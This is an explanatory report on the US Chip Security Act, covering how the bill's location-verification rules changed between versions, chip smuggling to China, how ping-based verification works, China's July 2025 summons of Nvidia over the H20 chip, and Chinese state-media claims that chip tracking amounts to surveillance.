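# Chinese objections to location verification in the US Chip Security Act

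## What the bill would require and the smuggling it is meant to stop

The Chip Security Act is a bill before the United States Congress that would make exporters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips show that the chips have not ended up where American law forbids them, above all in China. Companies use these chips to train and run AI systems, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has restricted their sale to China. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad, or forbid the sale. Chips still reach China through diversion, in which someone buys them lawfully in one country and then moves them to a country or user that the rules do not allow.

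Chinese regulators, diplomats and state media have objected to the bill, and to chip tracking in general, since mid-2025. They call it surveillance, a step towards remote control of Chinese computers, and part of a policy of containment. How accurate those charges are depends a good deal on the version of the bill.

### Sponsors and versions

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, the same month, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a lobbying note in favour of the bill, lists six more original cosponsors, bringing the House group to four Republicans and four Democrats. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members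 applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a close variant as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill.

| | May 2025, as introduced | July–August 2025, House drafts | 2026, committee text (March) and NDAA amendment (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered products | Chips and computers in four export-control categories (3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z) | The same, but Commerce may narrow the list to AI data-centre products | June: data-centre products only, without ordinary central processors or network switches |
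| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Main duty | Location verification on every covered chip | Audits, certifications, pings or another method of verifying location | Audits, attestations, pings or another method of detecting illegal diversion |
| Reporting | Licence holders report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | March: a rule must require reports when a check fails to clear a chip. June: the rule may do so |
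| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | None | Present | Present |
| Study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Present | Gone by August | Absent in June |

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, directed Commerce to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. Location verification means any method of checking that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. The bill's term "chip security mechanism" covers software, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device), hardware and physical measures, but whichever mechanism Commerce chose had to be on the chip.

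A redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), dated 15 July 2025, changed the bill's wording from "outfitted with" to "secured by". This would let Commerce accept an arrangement around the chip instead of a function inside it. The draft gives several examples of methods Commerce could accept. Auditors could visit the buyer's premises and count the chips. An American company that keeps control of its chips, such as a cloud provider running a data centre abroad, could certify that it still has them all. A chip could answer timed electronic signals, or pings. Commerce could also approve another method that establishes location with "significant confidence". Commerce would choose among these methods, so an exporter could not insist on audits.

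By 2026 the aim had also narrowed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee text, which requires a mechanism to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines such destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any others that Commerce adds. Showing that a chip is outside those countries takes less information than showing where it is.

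The reporting duty, by contrast, became broader. The May 2025 text would have required exporters to report only when they obtained credible information that something was wrong. The March 2026 text would require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that nothing is wrong, after a reasonable time for repairs. An exporter could therefore have to report a chip to BIS merely because it stopped responding.

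Every version of the bill would give Commerce two powers that matter for the Chinese objections. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of an exported chip in whatever way it thinks appropriate, and it could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. No version exempts chips that Commerce licenses for sale to China, so a lawful Chinese buyer of a covered chip would face the same rules as a data centre in Malaysia.

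### Kill switches and the study of altered chips

A kill switch lets an outside party disable a chip remotely. Geofencing makes a device stop working, or work differently, outside a set area. The May 2025 text mentioned neither. The earliest public version to mention them is the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 15 July 2025. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, so the clause cannot have been a response to that summons.

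The clause on kill switches is also weaker than the bill's supporters claim. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause is a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the act. Under it, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The act would therefore neither require nor prohibit a kill switch, and the June 2026 text adds that Commerce's other enforcement powers stay as they are.

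The May 2025 text gives the Chinese critics a stronger case. It ordered Commerce, together with the Defense Department, to assess further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of covered products "that have been illicitly acquired" and "workload verification methods", which check what sort of computation a chip performs. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, the U.S. Senate text obliged it to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the assessment. The permitted aims included any national security or foreign policy objective that Commerce considered appropriate.

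In the summer of 2025, a reader in Beijing could thus point to an official bill that opened a legal route to chips that their makers could alter after a sale. But the passage concerned chips acquired illegally, and it required Commerce to weigh the risk of new vulnerabilities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a clean draft dated 29 August 2025, no longer contained either item. It kept a catch-all under which Commerce would examine "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The June 2026 text keeps that phrase, but it provides that Commerce "may" require the improvements it identifies, where earlier versions used "shall".

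### How much smuggling there is

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips, because smugglers hide the trade. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The CAIS Action Fund uses an older estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024 alone. The two estimates are compatible if smuggling grew in 2025.

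Customs data offer a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Exporters hiding shipments of AI servers from the Malaysian authorities could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods in transit. The comparison also covers only one route. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace other routes, including purchases by universities and a chip importer with $4.6 billion of trade that was already under US scrutiny.

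In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. All three had ties to Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, and one was a co-founder. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary in favour of the bill, describes the operation as a $2.5 billion smuggling ring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the indictment alleges the defendants had already shipped the real servers to China when inspectors came. It alleges that they set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that they used hair dryers to move the labels.

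The same article reports a second case, of 25 March 2026, against two Americans and a Chinese national over a plan to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, while the 2024 estimate above implies $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the 600 "chips" were probably servers containing several chips each. Counts of smuggled hardware often mix up chips and servers, which is another reason to treat the totals with care.

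The Foreign Affairs Committee voted a week after the Super Micro indictment, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency. But the case also casts doubt on audits, one of the checks Commerce could choose, because the defendants had staged a display to mislead the auditors. Rehman similarly objects that the bill provides for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, so a smuggler with notice could move things around before the visit.

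### The supporters' case

Supporters argue that BIS cannot police this trade manually. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that "right now, there's no reliable way" for the bureau to know where chips end up after the first export. Avellar and Grunewald describe a bureau with a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for it in fiscal 2027, but they think even this would not be enough. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the extra work under the bill at ten full-time employees and $12 million over 2026–2031. That is affordable, but it means companies would have to do most of the checking.

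Supporters also argue that verification would permit more exports. If BIS cannot tell whether chips in Southeast Asia stay there, it must either refuse licences to honest buyers or let smugglers through. With a working check, it could approve larger shipments, and buyers would have less reason to turn to Chinese suppliers. Senator Tom Cotton's office presented the bill from the start as a way to "continue to expand access to U.S. technology" without weakening security.

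The bill does not itself relax any export controls. It asks Commerce to recommend changes that might allow "more flexibility" for countries that receive verified chips, and later drafts mention incentives such as faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would deny more licences under the bill than it does now. The act could lead BIS to refuse more doubtful buyers while trusted buyers receive larger shipments, but the larger shipments would depend on a later decision by Commerce.

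### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based location verification is the option closest to what Chinese critics mean by tracking. It relies on the unique secret cryptographic key that each advanced AI chip already carries. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with the key to prove its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

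The rest is arithmetic. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most

distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres

from the landmark. Suppose that a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,000 km. Beijing is some 4,500 km away, and a reply from there would need at least 45 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Beijing. It is not on Hainan either, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, at roughly 2,000 km. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

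A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip might be. Making the chip look closer to the landmark server that times the reply is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed links could shorten the response time, and such links do avoid the delays of the public internet. But even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, a signal needs 30 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Beijing and back. The risk is greater near China's border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need an answer within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and even a slightly longer time limit would defeat the test. A smuggler might also avoid the speed limit altogether by taking over a landmark server, or by extracting a chip's key and using it to answer from Singapore on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

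A successful ping shows the operator that a particular chip is switched on and connected, and gives its maximum distance from the landmark but not its address. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also explains that the ping does not carry the data the chip is processing or any description of its workload. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

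The CAIS Action Fund describes locating a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Doing this with one landmark requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark server must be very close to the chip. The system's precision therefore depends on how many landmarks there are and where they are. The group also argues that a ping is neither a kill switch nor a backdoor (a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security), because the owner would know about the software and control it. This is right about the ping itself, but it leaves open what else a firmware update might contain.

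If the owner of a chip in China does not want it found, the chip will not respond to pings. Pings therefore will not locate hidden chips, but they let honest owners show that their chips are outside China, and investigators can look into the chips that do not respond.

### Feasibility, cost and limits

Two studies from September 2026 examine whether location verification would work in practice. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It rates pings and physical inspections highest, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and schemes in which owners mail chips in for checking. It concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling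 more expensive. It adds that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have so far received too little attention.

Avellar and Grunewald are somewhat more optimistic. They rate pings as highly effective and the least intrusive of the strong methods, and estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. Those figures come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from IAPS, where Grunewald works, so they are not a second, independent estimate. Researchers have built a basic prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

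Avellar and Grunewald see the main gap as the period before installation. A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot answer a ping, so its diversion in transit goes unnoticed until somebody asks why it never came online. To counter faked response times and compromised landmarks, they suggest a central registry that ties each chip to a location, and dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion. They also suggest using pings for initial detection, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. CSET's researchers likewise favour pings backed by inspections. This combination would have made the Super Micro ruse harder, because a dummy server with a genuine sticker has no key to sign a reply with.

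The studies disagree about who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers, Nvidia or AMD, run the landmark network. CSET's researchers see a conflict of interest in that and would have a BIS-certified third party run the servers. For an American regulator, the question is whether the operator would report honestly. A Chinese customer would be answering pings from a US company under the first proposal and from a contractor approved by the US government under the second.

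## The July 2025 summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed for China to fit US export limits. China had acted against American chip companies before. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translates the regulator's statement in full, this was the first time it did so mainly because of American plans to verify chips' locations.

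### From the sales ban to the summons

Nvidia developed the H20 after the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. By the end of July Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*. The company evidently expected Chinese customers to buy them.

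On 21 July, within about a week of the reversal, China's Ministry of State Security issued a warning on its official WeChat account. It said foreign manufacturers might have deliberately built backdoors into some chips, smart devices and software, and could send a signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to make a device collect data and send it back. The ministry advised people in key confidential posts to use Chinese chips and operating systems, and it recommended ordinary precautions such as updating regularly and checking device logs. The examples in the warning fit phones better than the H20, a data-centre chip with no camera or microphone.

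Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed the Commerce Department and other agencies to explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips, to ensure that the chips were not in "countries of concern". The word "existing" implied that some chips already had such features, and a Chinese official could easily have read it as an admission.

American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm for trade talks on 28 and 29 July. The summons came two days after they finished.

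### What the CAC alleged

The CAC's statement, a few sentences long, began by asserting, without citing a source, that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. The official English version, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), was more cautious, stating that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

The CAC then said, accurately, that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" functions on exported advanced chips. Cotton's bill, introduced almost three months earlier, would have required location verification on every covered chip.

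The regulator then claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It did not name the experts or say where they had revealed this. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20 chips sold in China and to submit supporting material.

Only this last demand concerned the H20 itself. The rest was about what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia's engineers could supposedly do. The CAC gave no test result, firmware version or description of a flaw in the chip.

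News reports differed on whether the CAC had accused Nvidia of anything. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported an assertion that the H20 has a backdoor vulnerability because tracking and shutdown technologies are built into it. The translated statement supports a weaker reading, that the regulator suspected a risk and wanted an explanation. The next day, Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, also described the risk conditionally. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan called the summons normal international practice and discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks".

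### The legal basis and the Micron precedent

A summons (*yuetan*) is a formal regulatory interview under Chinese law and is not itself a penalty. The CAC relied on three laws, each of which allows regulators who find significant risks to summon a company and require it to correct the problem. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law covers network risks and applies to network operators. Article 44 of the Data Security Law covers data processing. Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers the handling of personal information and also lets a regulator order an outside compliance audit.

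These articles fit Nvidia poorly because it sells chips for other companies to run. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better because it covers suppliers that fail to fix security defects in their products or to report them promptly. The fines are trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. If a supplier refuses to correct the defect, or if harm results, it is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000), and the managers responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan each.

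A cybersecurity review would be much more serious. The ministries that take part in China's review system, including the Ministry of State Security, can seek a review of any product they believe may affect national security. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body, must approve the review. If a product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it.

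The CAC opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Geopolitechs reports that some infrastructure operators then removed Micron's products from their supply chains, and that private companies under no such obligation also became wary. Micron lost enough Chinese revenue that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with the Chinese government. A cybersecurity association with official backing called for a review of Intel's products, but the government had taken no substantial action by July 2025.

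No Chinese official had publicly mentioned a review of Nvidia at the time of the summons. But Micron's products had already failed one, so a private company deciding whether to order H20s had to consider that the chip might fail a review a few months later.

### Tracking, remote shutdown and backdoors

The CAC's statement treated tracking, remote shutdown and backdoors as one problem, but they are technically different. A timed ping can track a chip without reading its data or interrupting its work. Remote shutdown requires a channel for outside commands and firmware that carries them out. A backdoor is hidden by definition, so proof that Nvidia could build location checks would not show that it had hidden anything in the H20.

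The closest public match for what the CAC's unnamed experts said is a Reuters report from May 2025. In it, Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead in the House and a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed for the report agreed. Foster also described a planned bill that would direct regulators to write rules on tracking chips and on preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence.

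A Chinese official could have taken both parts of the CAC's claim from this report, although there is no proof that anyone did. The report supports the claim about tracking much more strongly than the claim about remote shutdown. The experts agreed that tracking was available, whereas the boot control was an idea for a future rule. A boot control also differs from a remote off switch, because it would keep an unlicensed chip from starting but would not let someone in the United States turn off a running one. The difference would be small if the chip's licence had to be renewed every few weeks, because refusing the renewal would then stop the chip.

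Calling the technology "mature" was an exaggeration even for tracking. The chips contained the cryptographic keys that a location check needs, but as of July 2025, Nvidia had not released any software that used them to verify location.

### Whether the bill would have covered the H20

The bill would probably not have applied to the H20 at all. The May 2025 text covered chips in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090. That category depends on a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is

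296 × 8 = 2,368.

The threshold also depends on a chip's performance per square millimetre. For a chip with the H20's density, the category starts at 2,400. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just below that threshold.

The sales ban of April 2025 subjected the H20 to export controls through a separate licence requirement, but did not put the chip in the category that the bill used. The distinction was easy to miss. DW, for example, told its Chinese readers that Cotton's bill covered AI chips under export restrictions, which seems to include the H20. Commerce could have reclassified the chip later, but the bill was not law in July 2025, so no H20 then in China could have contained a mechanism installed to comply with it.

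### Nvidia's denial

The same day, an Nvidia spokesperson said in a statement to the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). This answered the charges of remote shutdown and hidden access but did not address whether anyone could find out where a chip was.

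David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, gave a longer answer in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Much of the post addresses Washington, although CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* presents it as a rebuttal of the Chinese government. Reber wrote that "some pundits and policymakers" wanted hardware that could disable a chip without its owner's consent, and argued that this would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

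Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security so that one flaw cannot bring all of it down. A kill switch bypasses those layers, and anyone who learns to operate it controls every chip that has it. The owner cannot remove the switch because it is in the hardware. Reber also pointed out that when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked to eliminate them. A mandatory kill switch would require companies to create a similar flaw.

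Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications. The government kept a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws that would let outsiders tamper with the system, and users trusted it less because they knew the government had access.

Reber's argument against kill switches is good, and Chinese critics could adopt most of it unchanged. It is much weaker against location checks, because knowing a chip's rough position does not let an attacker stop it or read its data. Reber accepted monitoring software under certain conditions. He argued that features such as "find my phone" were not backdoors because they were optional and the user controlled them. His post could not settle whether the H20 had a backdoor, because it contained Nvidia's flat denial but cited no outside examination of the chip.

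### What Nvidia later built

It emerged in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own location software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report, describes an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software estimated location from communication delays and used the chips' confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove its identity. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately "in recent months", so it may well have been in development at the time of the summons. The company at first promoted the software as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their chips. It had not formally confirmed that the software could locate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

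In May 2026 Nvidia described the product, Fleet Intelligence, as a managed service that shows customers all their chips worldwide, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It is free and open source, so customers can inspect the code for hidden functions, although this does not tell them what the underlying firmware does.

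While Nvidia was developing this tool, its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, argued that the bill might be unworkable. In July 2025 the association and other industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility, according to Transformer. In March 2026 the association described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

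Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had been more positive in private, and that its representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, notes that by Foster's account Nvidia never put this in writing, and that the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it can work. By then the bill also accepted inspections and company attestations as alternatives to pings, so a company could call the bill's measures feasible without meaning that it could track every chip.

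On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

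The announcement also weakened the distinction Reber had drawn. A neocloud still knows about the software and consents to running it on its own machines, but it has little choice, because it can no longer refuse the software and remain an approved customer. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips.

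The CAC was therefore largely right about tracking, though early. Nvidia built location verification and now makes some foreign customers use it for the benefit of a US regulator. None of this supports the claim about remote shutdown or shows a backdoor in the H20. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. If it passed, it could bring American law much closer to what the CAC described, but for now it is one legislator's proposal.

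### What happened to Nvidia's sales in China

The CAC is not known to have published any technical finding about the H20 or opened a formal review. Instead, by 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had quietly sent notices to a range of companies discouraging purchases of the chip, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The effect resembled Micron's exclusion, but Nvidia had no published ruling to contest.

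The US government gained a financial interest in the sales in August, when Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences (Associated Press, *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, 2026).

The same article reports that in January 2026 the United States approved licences, with conditions, for the much more powerful H200. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), an export enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China by 24 February. The lack of sales alone does not show whether American conditions or Chinese reluctance was the cause.

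Unlike the H20, the H200 is far above the 3A090 threshold, so a Chinese company that lawfully bought H200s after the bill took effect could have to accept the checks that the CAC had complained about with the H20.

### Why Beijing acted

The Chinese government said it summoned Nvidia to protect the security of Chinese users, and there are grounds for taking this seriously. In the three months before the summons, Congress had received a bill on chip tracking and the White House had endorsed the idea. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that five days after the summons, a senior US official confirmed discussions of "software or physical changes" to chips. Even without finding a flaw in the H20, a security official in Beijing could worry about what the next shipment or firmware update might contain. The later guidance was also strictest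 for sensitive work, as one would expect if the worry was genuine.

The CAC published no finding, which counts against the stronger claim that it knew of a backdoor. Chinese experts had said that confirmed risks would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's global business, so a regulator with proof would have had good reason to publish it, unless that would have revealed how it got the proof.

Support for Chinese chipmakers is another plausible motive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the return of the H20 by saying that it was not an advanced chip and that selling it could limit the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chip company. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after these remarks, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to discourage sales of the chip. Concern about supply was another reason. *China Reconsiders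 U.S. AI Processors* describes a government wary of American control over its supply of high-end chips, which Washington had cut off in April and restored in July.

The argument that China used the summons as a bargaining tool depends mostly on timing. The summons came two days after the Stockholm talks, and China's Ministry of Commerce had recently denied that the United States had allowed H20 sales at China's request. If China had not asked for the chip, it owed nothing in return. A summons is also useful in negotiations because the government can drop it quietly or escalate it to a full review, and the Micron case had shown that a review could get senior American politicians to negotiate. But no public evidence links the summons to a particular Chinese demand.

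These motives are compatible, and different ministries may have had different ones. Security concerns explain why the CAC focused on tracking and acted when it did. Support for domestic chipmakers better explains why officials discouraged ordinary commercial purchases without publishing any evidence against the chip, since it gave Beijing a reason to steer buyers away from the H20 regardless of how Nvidia answered the CAC.

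## The August 2025 state-media case that tracking is surveillance

The CAC published no evidence against the H20, so Chinese state media made the public case against American chips. In the first half of August 2025 they attacked the Chip Security Act, which was only a proposal; the H20, which Chinese companies were already using; and tracking devices that US investigators had hidden in some shipments of AI servers. Some writers presented all three as a single American programme.

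### From the People's Daily to CGTN

Meng Fanzhe's "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" appeared on 1 August, the day after the summons. Meng demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. He imagined an electric car stopping in the middle of a motorway and a patient's equipment failing during remote surgery, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*. Both scenarios concern backdoors and could happen without anyone knowing where the chip is.

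News organisations around the world attributed the piece to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, disputes how much authority this gives the piece, because it never ran in the printed paper. Meng posted it with a video to the commentary section's WeChat account and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". He did not use the formal byline, "a People's Daily commentator", which would have signalled the consensus of the leadership. Bandurski calls the post an attack-dog tactic, designed to spread online and make Nvidia uncomfortable. Meng helps edit the newspaper's commentary page, so the post was still official in a looser sense.

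On 4 August the state-run English-language newspaper China Daily published an unsigned comment piece, *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025). It mentioned tracking only in passing. Its main complaint was that Washington had allowed H20 sales in order to hold back Huawei's Ascend chips.

The most technical piece, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It said that Foster had led a bill to put "backdoors" in exported chips and wanted both tracking and remote shutdown. But Foster's second aim was only to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described this as harder to build than a location check, and the bill that Foster went on to co-lead did not include it.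 A location check is also not a backdoor if a published law requires it, because it isn't hidden.

Most of the article explains how someone could build a shutdown function into an H20. A circuit in the power management module could cut the power after 500 hours of use. Altered boot firmware could prevent the chip from starting in the wrong place. An update to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips, could activate a hidden function. All of this is possible, but the article gives no evidence that Nvidia did any of it. The 500-hour timer is also implausible for chips already in use. A chip that runs continuously reaches 500 hours in three weeks, so H20s that went into service before the April sales ban would have shut down long before August. The absence of such shutdowns doesn't rule out a much longer timer or a function activated by a future update.

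Yuyuan Tantian had better evidence in a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposed "on-chip governance", including licences that expire, location checks, monitoring of workloads and limits on using chips in large clusters. It also found that leading chips already had many of the necessary functions. So some influential Americans wanted much more than location checks. But Yuyuan Tantian presented the think tank's proposal as a mechanism that the United States had designed.

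The article ended with two complaints unrelated to security. It said the H20 had only about 20% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and missed a Chinese energy-efficiency standard. According to Reuters, the article concluded that consumers "have the option not to buy it".

In the Global Times article *警惕！芯片安装“后门”，招数不少*, published around 12 August, Ma and Wu (2025) more accurately described the boot control as something Foster personally advocated. They also quoted experts who said that American agencies could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge.

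That week Reuters reported that US authorities had been hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), which carries the report, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. American investigators have used trackers for decades on other export-controlled goods, such as aircraft parts. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. BIS is typically involved, sometimes with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. Dell said it knew of no such government initiative, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

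Xinhua, the state news agency, responded on 15 August with a commentary accusing Washington of having the "instincts of a surveillance empire". China Daily reposted it two days later and named the author as Zeng Yan. A signed Xinhua commentary is more formal than a WeChat post, but it is not a government statement.

Zeng (2025), in *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, combined the bill, the summons over the H20 and the shipment trackers into one story. Zeng wrote that lawmakers were pushing for "hardware kill switches" through the Chip Security Act, and that the bill could "potentially allow remote disabling without user consent". No version of the bill contains such a power. The closest provision was a clause in the May 2025 text on studying ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and Commerce could later have made such modifications a requirement. That clause gives some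 basis for the word "potentially", but not for the claim that lawmakers were using the bill to push for kill switches.

The phrase about consent may come from the post for Nvidia in which Reber warned of controls that could "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". Zeng also quoted Reber's phrase "an open invitation for disaster" and applied it to both kill switches and tracking devices. Reber had applied it only to kill switches built into hardware, and had accepted location software that the user controls.

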